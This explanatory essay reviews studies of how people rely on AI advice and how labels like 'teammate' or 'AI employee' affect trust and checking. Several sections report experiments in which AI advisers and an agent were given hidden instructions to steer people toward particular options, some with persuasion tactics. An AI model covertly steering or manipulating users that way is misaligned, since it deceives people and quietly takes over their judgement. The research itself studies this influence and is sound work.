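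People can also be satisfied with advice that harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in *PNAS*. Before and after talking to an AI adviser, 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. One adviser was neutral. Two others had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and one of these also had persuasion tactics to use.

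The two misaligned advisers increased people's preference for a worse option by as much as 38 percentage points on financial problems and by at most 20 points on emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87 and 79 per cent of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral one, so the ratings partly reflected the difference. In the emotional scenarios, about 87 per cent called one of the misaligned advisers helpful, almost the same as for the neutral one.

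### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, an option most experiments on AI advice don't measure. Marcoccia and colleagues focused on it in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them say they didn't know. They chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

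Without AI and with no money at stake, participants declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the questions, depending on the experiment. When they could consult the AI, they declined between 1 and 6 per cent. The rate was just as low in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. People with AI answered more questions but got only 9.2 per cent right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it.

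The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

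People without AI were well calibrated on average, with confidence of about 30 per cent and accuracy of 28 per cent. With AI, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 66 percentage points. AI nearly doubled confidence when money was at stake and raised it about two and a half times when it was not.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to the AI, because it was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. More capable models often answered five of the six questions correctly, so someone used to better chatbots had some reason to expect a right answer. The experiments show overreliance in the sense that people followed wrong advice, but not that everyone who did so was careless. It also remains untested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right.

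The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse as the result of a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar tool. The researchers randomly assigned people to the groups, so a similar share of each group could probably have answered correctly alone. Some people with AI must have given up a right answer, or stopped trying to find one, because a wrong answer was available from the AI.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the third experiment, participants consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions when they could win or lose money, compared with 5.4 when they couldn't. In the next two experiments, reminders of the stakes before every question raised accuracy with AI from 11 to 16 per cent and from 7 to 14 per cent, but didn't change accuracy without AI. People could evidently overrule the AI more often when they had a reason to, but they still did so too rarely. Under the payment rules, the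 average participant in the third experiment would have lost about 8 cents over six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

These results seem to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that people gave language models only about 29 per cent of the weight they deserved. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Many people can work out an answer to a school mathematics problem and will defend it, but few have any idea what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People may well rely too little on an AI when they have their own view and too much when they have none.

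### Experts and an agent with a hidden preference

People usually assume that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the experts make the important choices, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested that assumption in a randomised trial. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported the trial in October 2026. Amaç Herdağdelen worked on it through the company's fellows programme.

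The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They worked with the agent Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms and wanted to know whether to expand or close it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent to be worth keeping.

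The analysis involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield for each unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity | Changes over time in each group ("difference-in-differences") |
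| Farms covered | The whole membership | Farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Close the service | Expand it |

Such choices can determine the result. For example, if the service raised yields by 5 per cent and costs by 4 per cent, it would pass the cooperative's test on yield per hectare but fail it on yield per unit of cost.

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other. Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The same rate would result if the agent determined 72 of every 100 decisions and people made the other 28 independently, matching its option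 in half of them by chance.

When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a position, they switched 60 per cent of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In 77 per cent of cases, however, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39 per cent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

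The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds up, an agent can influence a recommendation without arguing for it, by influencing the choices that lead up to it.

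The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or stated trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its results don't support using a trust questionnaire to predict who will follow an agent. Expertise may have helped more in the data-science test because some solutions there were invalid and an expert could recognise them, whereas the agent's suggestions in the farming task contained no mistakes.

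The effect may not be the same size in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to take sides, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Jana Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, was not surprised by the result. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a decision matters more to them. The trial also had no group working with an opinionated human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive.

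### Reliance where no answer is correct

The participants who followed the agent did not overrely on it in the usual sense, since both options were defensible. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated here either, because they require a correct answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured influence instead. If an analyst chooses yield per hectare when the agent favours it, but would have chosen yield per unit of cost if the random assignment had gone the other way, the agent changed the decision, whichever measure is better. Randomisation can show how often this happens across a group, but it can't identify which individual decisions the agent changed.

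An analyst who accepts a good argument from the agent for using yield per hectare has been influenced appropriately, but one who never considered the alternative has handed over the decision. Both submit the same report, and the agent made it harder to tell them apart because it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

On moral questions, people may care as much about the reasons behind advice as about the advice itself. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. When they chose which of three AI advisers to ask, their most common choice, made 40 per cent of the time, was one that reasoned from their own values but recommended the option those values did not favour. Counting how often people accept an AI's recommendations would not show what they valued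 in that adviser.

People became warier as the AI's role grew. In new, hypothetical tasks, they rejected all the advisers in 12 per cent of choices when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf.

### Whose judgement was it?

After the farming analysis, 52 per cent of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any of their answers. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory is an unlikely explanation. According to KIberblick, those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

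This sense of ownership may be justified, since people often adopt colleagues' arguments as their own, and the participants did submit the reports. But it makes their accounts a poor guide to how much the agent influenced them. If a manager had asked whether they made the decision themselves, they would often have said yes, even when a coin flip had determined it.

A signature on a report is also weaker evidence of independent judgement if many analysts use the same agent. When not instructed to take sides, the agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Suppose two analysts, working independently, were equally likely to choose either option on each of the four analytical decisions. They would agree on all four about 6 per cent of the time. If both used agents with the same preferences and followed them 86 per cent of the time, that figure would rise to about 33 per cent. A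 client who hired both for a second opinion might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. A reviewer who looked only for errors would have preferred the AI-assisted reports and would have had no reason to ask who chose the measure of productivity.

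## Whether AI should be called a teammate, and what the word does to trust

People usually hear an AI described before they see it get anything right or wrong, so the description may affect how much they trust it. Companies such as Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates, according to Hoffa's *Teammate or tool?*, an article from Purdue University. Supporters of the word think it describes how people and AI should work together and may make people more willing to do so. Critics think it misleads people about what a machine can do and who is responsible for it.

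### The case for the word

The idea of automation as a "team player" was partly a reaction to machines that did a great deal with little explanation. If an update makes the bank's software stricter with self-employed applicants and the screen doesn't show the change, the loan officer will misjudge its recommendations until she notices the pattern. She would expect a colleague to tell her about a change in policy.

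Researchers in human–autonomy teaming, who study people working with machines that act partly on their own, argue that in interdependent work each side has to be able to predict the other, and the person has to be able to redirect the machine when their goals differ. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues listed ten challenges in making a machine work as well as a human teammate, including making it predictable, controllable and able to negotiate about goals. Used this way, "teammate" sets a demanding standard for designers, though simple tools such as calculators don't need to meet it.

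Some definitions require much less. One by O'Neill and colleagues (2022) requires only the fifth of ten levels of autonomy on a common scale, at which a machine carries out its own suggestion once a person approves. Loan software that recommends a refusal and sends the letter when the officer clicks "agree" would meet this autonomy requirement.

The other main argument for calling AI a teammate is that people might accept its advice more readily. In experiments with human groups, even a shared group name or matching pens and name tags made people more likely to accept a newcomer's ideas. If "teammate" had the same effect, it might help people who give an AI's advice too little weight.

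Language models have made the comparison with colleagues seem more natural. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that earlier research mostly treated AI as a tool, like a spreadsheet, whereas language models learn from human language and often act more like a person. People also bring to AI some of the expectations they have of colleagues. According to research reviewed in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), they tend to prefer teammates that volunteer information and respond to them. However, AI agents that disclose more do not always gain more trust or improve decisions.

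### The case against it

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots "fail as teammates". Robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, so Groom and Nass expected that they would prove untrustworthy and that human teams would reject them. They thought that calling a robot a teammate made this worse, because people then expect it to fill a human role and react badly when it can't. They also noted that robots have no personal needs. Lending software loses nothing when a loan is wrongly refused, though the loan officer may lose her bonus and the bank may lose a customer.

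Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, writes in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, that computers are never liable or accountable, and that talk of partnership obscures who is responsible. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", which made it clearer that a pilot is responsible for what the drone does.

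He also thinks the metaphor leads designers to build worse machines. One team designed a rescue robot that sent its operators written messages describing what its camera showed, as a human scout might, although a photograph would have given them more information faster. He argues that designers who copy people neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases and displaying a lot of information at once. He prefers the term "supertool", or "tele-bot" for a remotely controlled device.

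Defenders of "teammate" can reply that the word describes how the work of people and AI fits together and implies nothing about legal status. Their definitions support this, but people who hear the word may not have read them. The designers and developers whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed were often unsure who was responsible for an error once they thought of a model as a teammate. Defenders can also say that Groom and Nass wrote about the robots of 2007, and that today's AI disappoints people less. But people also tend to expect more of an AI that talks like a colleague.

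Shneiderman answers the coordination argument by saying that designers can build proven features of the teammate model into devices that people control. He seems to be right, because the bank's software could announce its update without anyone calling it a colleague. The need for coordination is therefore a better reason for the features than for the word "teammate". His idea of a person steering a device fits less well when an AI agent works for hours between instructions, although someone must still be responsible for what it does. He directs his objection at designers and doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates.

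Bruni et al., who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" because it ignores the characteristics of real systems, and they suggest "sidekick" instead. Experiments can test the separate claim that calling an AI a "teammate" makes people more accepting of it.

### The blue team and the green computer

Nass helped start this line of research before he criticised it. He and his colleagues at Stanford had found that people are polite to computers, rating a computer's performance more kindly when they were asked for the rating on that computer than on a different one. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon then tested what it takes for people to treat a computer as a teammate.

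Fifty-six students each ranked 12 items, such as a torch, a mirror and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged information about each item with a computer and made a final ranking. Half were told they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer". The others were told they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Half of each group were also told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that the researchers would evaluate them on their own work alone.

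The F-value for each outcome in the table compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. In an experiment of this size, a value above about 4 is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Shared evaluation | "Blue team" label |
|---|---|---|
| Felt part of a team with the computer | 12.46 | 0.88 |
| Felt similar to the computer | 10.64 | 0.02 |
| Felt cooperative | 27.90 | 0.02 |
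| Felt open to its influence | 14.34 | 0.02 |
| Rated its information as good | 8.62 | 0.96 |
| Rated its information as friendly | 4.92 | 0.62 |
| Moved their ranking towards the computer's | 10.80 | 0.23 |

Sharing an evaluation affected everything the researchers measured, including what people did. The F-value in the last row corresponds to a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations in how closely the final rankings matched the computer's. The label had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

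Believing that they would be evaluated jointly with the computer made students follow its advice more, and in this case they had no good reason to. The computer presented the same text in every group and derived its ranking mechanically from the student's own. An item the student had placed second, for example, always came fifth. The ranking therefore contained no independent knowledge of deserts. Some students may also have guessed that a joint evaluation would reward agreement.

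It is less certain that the label had no effect. With 28 students on each side, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Nass and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough because the label's F-values were all below 1, but that does not rule out a moderate effect. They suggest that a team name may work only when it leads people to feel dependent on each other. If so, a bank that wanted officers to treat its software as a teammate would achieve more by scoring officers and software jointly than by renaming the software, though it might regret the result.

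### Presenting a language model as a teammate

The computer in the 1996 experiment exchanged fixed messages. In a much larger experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work online with a commercial language model on an interdependent task in real time. The researchers presented the model as either a tool or a teammate.

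People trusted the model more when it was introduced as a teammate, and their conversations with it were more positive. They also generally rated the "teammate" highly for acceptance and performance, though high ratings in one group do not show that the label raised them. Participants' earlier experiences with AI still predicted what they thought of the model.

This is the best evidence that the word can increase trust, because the researchers varied how they presented the system and participants worked with a real one. It does not show whether the extra trust was warranted, which depends on whether people had trusted the model too little or too much to begin with. Whether such labels affect how carefully people check an AI's work is a separate question.

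The result also conflicts with a 2023 finding by Flathmann and others that calling an AI a teammate could cause discomfort. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue, told Hoffa that everyday people usually react badly to the idea because it makes them worry about their jobs or feel devalued. She added that research had not yet shown any benefit from calling AI a teammate and trying to integrate it as one. Her statement is compatible with a rise in trust if "benefit" means better cooperation or better work.

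### When the same label helps and hurts

Harris-Watson and two colleagues ran three studies that may explain some of the conflict. They focused on mind perception, or how much people attribute mental states to something. Its two parts are agency (planning and acting on goals) and conscious experience (feelings and sensations).

The first study was a survey of 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each thought of one AI and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it. Employees who attributed more agency to the AI found it more useful and easier to use. Those who attributed more conscious experience to it had more of the kind of trust that depends on care and concern.

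The other two studies were experiments in which students read about a newcomer joining their team. In one, with 485 students, the newcomer was either a human or an AI, and the description called it either a "teammate" or a "support". An AI "teammate" scored 4.68 out of 7 for agency and an AI "support" 4.35, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label made no difference to how students saw a human newcomer, presumably because they already assumed that a person has a mind.

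The last experiment used a starker contrast, "tool" against "teammate", with 505 students, and the newcomer was always an AI. "Teammate" clearly increased both parts of mind perception. It also had two opposite effects on acceptance, which the researchers separated with a statistical model. The middle column of the table shows how much the label changed acceptance by making the AI seem to have more agency. The last column shows how much acceptance differed between the two labels among people who attributed the same amount of mind to the AI. Both columns are in points on the questionnaire scales.

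| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact with the AI | +0.13 | −0.35 |

If one student reads about a "tool" and another about a "teammate", and both think it equally capable of planning, the model predicts that the second student will be less keen to work with it. Across the whole sample, the two effects partly cancelled out, and the label seemed to make no significant difference to two of the three outcomes until the researchers accounted for mind perception. An experiment that measured only acceptance could therefore find a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on the relative strength of the two effects.

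The positive effect is easier to believe than the negative one. The researchers randomly assigned the label each student read, but not how much of a mind the student then saw in the AI. Students who saw little mind in a "teammate" may differ from those who saw just as little in a "tool", for instance by being more sceptical of AI in general, and that difference could show up in the model as an effect of the word. The negative effect was also inconsistent across the studies. Harris-Watson and her colleagues suggest that it might come from fear for one's job, but they did not test this. The students also read only a short description of an AI they never used, which may exaggerate the influence of a word. Harris-Watson and her colleagues recommend in-between labels such as "support" or "assistant" for today's systems.

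"Teammate" may also emphasise the wrong quality, because it suggests fellowship when people mainly want an AI to be right. In an earlier study, Harris-Watson told participants that they were working with an AI when their partner was really a person. People usually prefer likeable colleagues to competent ones, but competence mattered more to these participants. Studies cited in *Out of sync* (2026) found that people commonly see AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth.

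### Seeing a teammate and being told about one

Hoffmann and colleagues randomly assigned 217 people to imagine working with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate, but the descriptions did not change how people saw it. The researchers then regrouped participants by their own ratings of the AI's role. Those who saw it as a teammate reported a more cohesive team, and the strength of this link depended on how much they trusted the AI.

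Regrouping people by whether they said they saw the AI as a teammate gives up the advantage of random assignment, because whatever made someone see a teammate may also have made them report a cohesive team. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a company can make its teams more cohesive by getting people to see AI as a teammate.

In an invented example of how this can happen, 100 of 200 people like AI and rate their team's cohesion at 5, whether they see the AI as a tool or a teammate. The other 100 dislike AI and rate cohesion at 3, also regardless of how they see it.

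| | See a teammate | See a tool | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like AI | 70 people | 30 people | 5 |
| Dislike AI | 30 people | 70 people | 3 |
| Average cohesion | 4.4 | 3.6 | |

People who see the AI as a teammate report cohesion 0.8 points higher than those who don't, even though seeing it that way has no effect on anyone's reported cohesion. If all 200 people were persuaded to see the AI as a teammate, the average would stay at exactly 4.

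The survey of 751 employees has the same limitation. People may come to regard an AI as a teammate because it has been useful, in which case calling it one would add nothing. Researchers have to vary the label to find out what it does. The evidence that the word "teammate" raises trust therefore comes mainly from the experiment with 778 people and from the one with 505 students, where the effect was indirect, through mind perception. Findings about people who already see an AI as a teammate give an organisation little guidance on what to call its software.

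### How an AI member changes the people around it

Some experiments compare an AI team member with a human one, so they test the effect of the AI's presence but not the effect of calling it a teammate. *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta, 2024) found that people paired with an AI identified less with their team and trusted their partner's competence less than people paired with a human. In teams of three, trust did not differ between teams with an AI and all-human teams.

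*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, by Nia Nixon and colleagues (July 2026), reports a trial at the University of California, Irvine, on how humans interact with each other when they have an AI teammate. It compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and played a team member called "Clever Lamarr".

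*The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the AI contributed most to the conversation in all 16 of its teams, but that its messages contained less new information than the students'. The researchers also used software to measure how much each person's messages picked up on what others had written (responsivity) and how much others picked up on theirs (social impact).

| Average per student | Teams with an AI | All-human teams |
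|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in teams with an AI. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Students with an AI teammate also felt more strongly that voice and influence were unequal, and they may have been right, since the AI talked the most.

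Students in the AI teams also participated less, which SmarterArticles takes as a sign that the AI crowded them out. But if participation means a share of the conversation, the drop follows from how shares are calculated. In an all-human team of three, the average share is always a third. If an AI takes 40 per cent, the two students must average 30 per cent each, even if they write as much as they would have otherwise.

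The more an AI dominated its team, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. If each of the 16 teams is treated as one observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be very strong or close to zero. Nobody varied how much the AI talked, so its talking may not be why students felt less valued.

The larger weakness is that the teams with an AI had two humans, while the teams without one had three. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) notes that group size by itself affects participation. Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, also objects that the study tested only one talkative AI persona on students who had just met, and that it lacked strong measures of decision quality. A comparison with pairs of students working without an AI would show whether the AI made the pairs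 work less well together or merely failed to replace a third person.

Other experiments weaken some of these objections. An earlier study by Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), which shared several researchers with the Irvine trial, found that GPT-4 also steered the group's decisions in a wordy and socially detached way, so the problem is not confined to one small model. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, human-only teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than teams with an AI collaborator.

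Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap grew or shrank during the 18 minutes, and concluded that the social harm was immediate. With only 33 teams, they could easily have missed a gradual change, and one short session cannot show whether colleagues who work together for months would adjust.

None of these studies shows whether the word "teammate" caused the harm. In the Irvine trial, the AI posed as a peer in every team that had one, so a model that talked just as much but was called a "decision-support tool" might have done the same harm. To test the word's effect, researchers would have to put the same AI in every team and change only how it was introduced.

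People may also turn to an AI because it is easier to talk to. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes group discussions of ethical problems in which people often addressed their questions and criticisms to the AI agents taking part. They considered the other humans' contributions more valuable, but worried that questioning a person would seem confrontational and harm relations in the group. They also felt less pressure to speak, because the discussion could continue without them.

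## What the employee or teammate label does to checking and effort

People who speak less in a discussion because an AI will keep it going may be social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share it. Psychologists first studied this in human groups, where people pulled a rope, clapped or shouted with less effort together than alone. The effect tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what. If calling an AI a "teammate" or "employee" makes people feel that it shares the job of checking, they may check less.

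The loan officer loafs when she checks less carefully because she believes someone else is checking too. Unlike overreliance, loafing can occur even when the recommendation is right, so she could loaf for months without harm if the software made no mistakes.

Some loss of effort is sensible when other people check the same work. By the earlier rule, a check is worth making if the loss it prevents on average, p · d · L, is greater than its cost, c. If a colleague will catch a share s of the errors anyway, the condition becomes:

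p · (1 − s) · d · L > c

In the earlier example, the officer's check cost £20 and saved £50 on average. If a colleague will catch 70 per cent of the errors, her check saves only £15, so the bank gains when she skips it. But her colleague may skip a check for the same reason, and an AI "colleague" may not be checking anything.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In 2023 Dietlind Cymek and two colleagues tested for social loafing in people working with a robot. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half inspected boards that a robot had already checked and marked. The robot missed some defects late in the session. People working alone found about four in five of these, while those working after the robot found about three in five.

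Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the task, looked over about as much of each board, and rated their own effort similarly. The people working with the robot seem to have looked at the right places but with less attention, which timing them would not have revealed.

The experiment compared a robot's help with no help, so it provides little evidence about labels. People who had watched the robot mark defects correctly also had good reason to expect that few remained, which makes it hard to separate loafing from reasonable trust.

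### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how the label "AI employee" affects managers in human resources (HR) and finance. They define an AI employee as an AI agent that an organisation has given a standard role, with defined tasks, access to data and perhaps some authority to act. The technology is often the same as in a tool that a person operates. Their hypothetical example is an agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders, has a job description and gets monthly performance reviews, but cannot release a payment until a human manager signs.

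They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives. Of these, 31 per cent said that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said that their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a workflow chart. Among managers at companies that listed agents, 76 per cent said that their organisation still framed AI as a tool, while only 51 per cent said that it framed AI as a teammate.

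About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but a random assignment determined who had supposedly drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used (261 people);
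- ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to the manager (274 people);
- Alex, a human employee reporting to the manager (278 people).

The descriptions differed in several ways, including role, name and length of service, and the experiment tested these together. In the finance version, the first group read that "you used an AI tool" and had only recently started using it. The second read that ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. Someone might check ALEX-3's work less because of those six months, as people do with a colleague who has settled in.

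Wiles and colleagues expected the package to affect how managers saw their role. Managers feel that an error in a spreadsheet is their own, but when they approve an employee's draft, they are supervising someone else's work. The researchers expected this effect mainly where "AI employee" was already an official category, because elsewhere the phrase might seem meaningless.

### How the researchers measured checking

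Counting the errors that a manager found would reward anyone who flagged nearly everything. Wiles and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flagged. The formula is:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. Precision is 8/12 (0.67), recall is 8/20 (0.40) and F1 is 0.50. A manager who flagged 100 passages and caught all 20 errors would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so F1 would be only 0.33. In the experiment, managers who reviewed a tool's drafts caught 41 per cent of the errors on average, and 71 per cent of their flags were right. The F1 results cover the 713 people who submitted reviewed documents.

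The researchers also asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents again. Nearly everyone said yes when they had nothing to lose by it, so the answers revealed little. The researchers then asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the same number.

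Requesting a review left a manager three tickets better off if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and three worse off otherwise. It therefore increased their expected number of tickets if they thought there was a more than 50% chance that they had caught fewer than half. Fewer than half of the managers requested a review of the tool's drafts, although the typical manager had missed more than half of the errors.

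Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and anyone else.

### No average effect, and a large one in a subgroup

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy (F1) runs from about −0.04 to +0.03. Managers in general may therefore have checked a little less well when they read about ALEX-3, but a large drop is unlikely.

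The results were very different among managers whose companies already had AI on the chart. The table shows the effect of crediting a draft to ALEX-3 instead of to a tool, with F1 multiplied by 100 and everything else in percentage points. The third column gives the level for managers at companies with AI on the chart when they thought a tool had written the draft.

| Outcome | Change, all managers | Change, no AI on chart | Level with "tool", AI on chart | Change, AI on chart |
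|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.3 | +1.5 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Errors caught (recall) | −0.3 | +1.5 | 37 | −7.1 |
| Requested a review with tickets at stake | +2.2 | −3.1 | 50 | +22.1 |
| Accountability given to oneself | −1.5 | +0.5 | 51 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.1 | +1.7 | 19 | +8.4 |
| Accountability given to the team | −2.6 | −4.1 | 21 | +2.8 |

These managers' accuracy fell by about 16 per cent, from 0.44 with the tool to about 0.37, and the share who asked for a review rose by 44 per cent, from 50 per cent to about 72 per cent. They still held themselves more accountable (about 42 points) than the AI (about 27).

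Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", a gap between who people feel is responsible and who an organisation can hold responsible. One manager they interviewed said that if the AI errs, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The manager also acknowledged that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus.

### Passing the work on or recognising a poor review

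One possible explanation for the increase in requests for review is social loafing, in which managers leave the effort to the next reviewer. Wiles told the trade publication HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers were "kicking it down the road" because they felt the work was already not their job.

But the managers who caught fewer errors also had more reason to ask for help. In this subgroup, the label raised the share who made the right decision about a second review (asking after catching few errors or declining after catching many) by about 17 percentage points, from roughly half. The managers may have known that their review was poor. They could also have scored better without knowing it, because most people caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking was usually right.

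A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second reviewer. Suppose the reviewer catches 37 per cent of the remaining errors, and managers request reviews equally often whether they did well or badly.

| | Credited to a tool | Credited to ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First manager catches | 37% | 30% |
| Drafts that get a second review | 50% | 72% |
| Caught after both stages | 49% | 49% |

On these assumptions, the company would miss no more errors than before but would pay for 22 extra reviews per 100 drafts. It would miss more errors if the second reviewer also saw ALEX-3's name and checked less carefully, or assumed the first manager had been thorough.

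### How far to trust the subgroup result

The paper does not state how many of the 813 managers had AI on their company's chart. If the survey's 23 per cent applies to them, each group had about 60 such managers, or about 55 for the F1 score. At that size, the 22-point rise in requests for review amounts to about 14 people.

These groups are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points worse at companies with AI on the chart than at other companies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. For requests for review, the difference was 25 points, with an interval from about 8 to 42. The differences in the manager's and the AI's accountability were significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the shift in blame is the least well supported of the three main findings.

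The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The draft tests whether the chart mattered for 24 outcomes. If it never mattered, about one of these tests would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Four passed, but they amount to two findings, because F1 overlaps with recall and requesting a review overlaps with making the right decision about it. The evidence on requests for review is stronger because it would pass a much stricter threshold than 5 per cent.

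A subgroup result is more convincing if the researchers planned to look for it. The trial's public registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), predates the experiment, and its planned sample of about 790 people was close to the actual number. It lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about governance and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes. It mentions neither accountability nor a split by organisation chart, but the detailed analysis plan is not public and may have included the split. Wiles and colleagues asked managers about the charts before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced their answers.

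Even if the effect is real, the chart may not be the cause, because nobody randomly assigned companies to put AI on their charts. Managers at companies that did so were more likely to work at large firms and to be below director level (43 per cent, compared with 30 per cent elsewhere). They may also have worked with better AI agents and learned to check them less. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, working in the technology industry and company size did not produce the same pattern, but they report no such test for seniority.

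The label's effect on blame may depend on more than official recognition of the AI. At companies with up to 1,000 employees, the label shifted about 5.5 points of accountability onto the AI, a clearly significant change. Larger companies showed almost no shift, even though they are more likely to have AI on the organization chart.

### What the human employee adds

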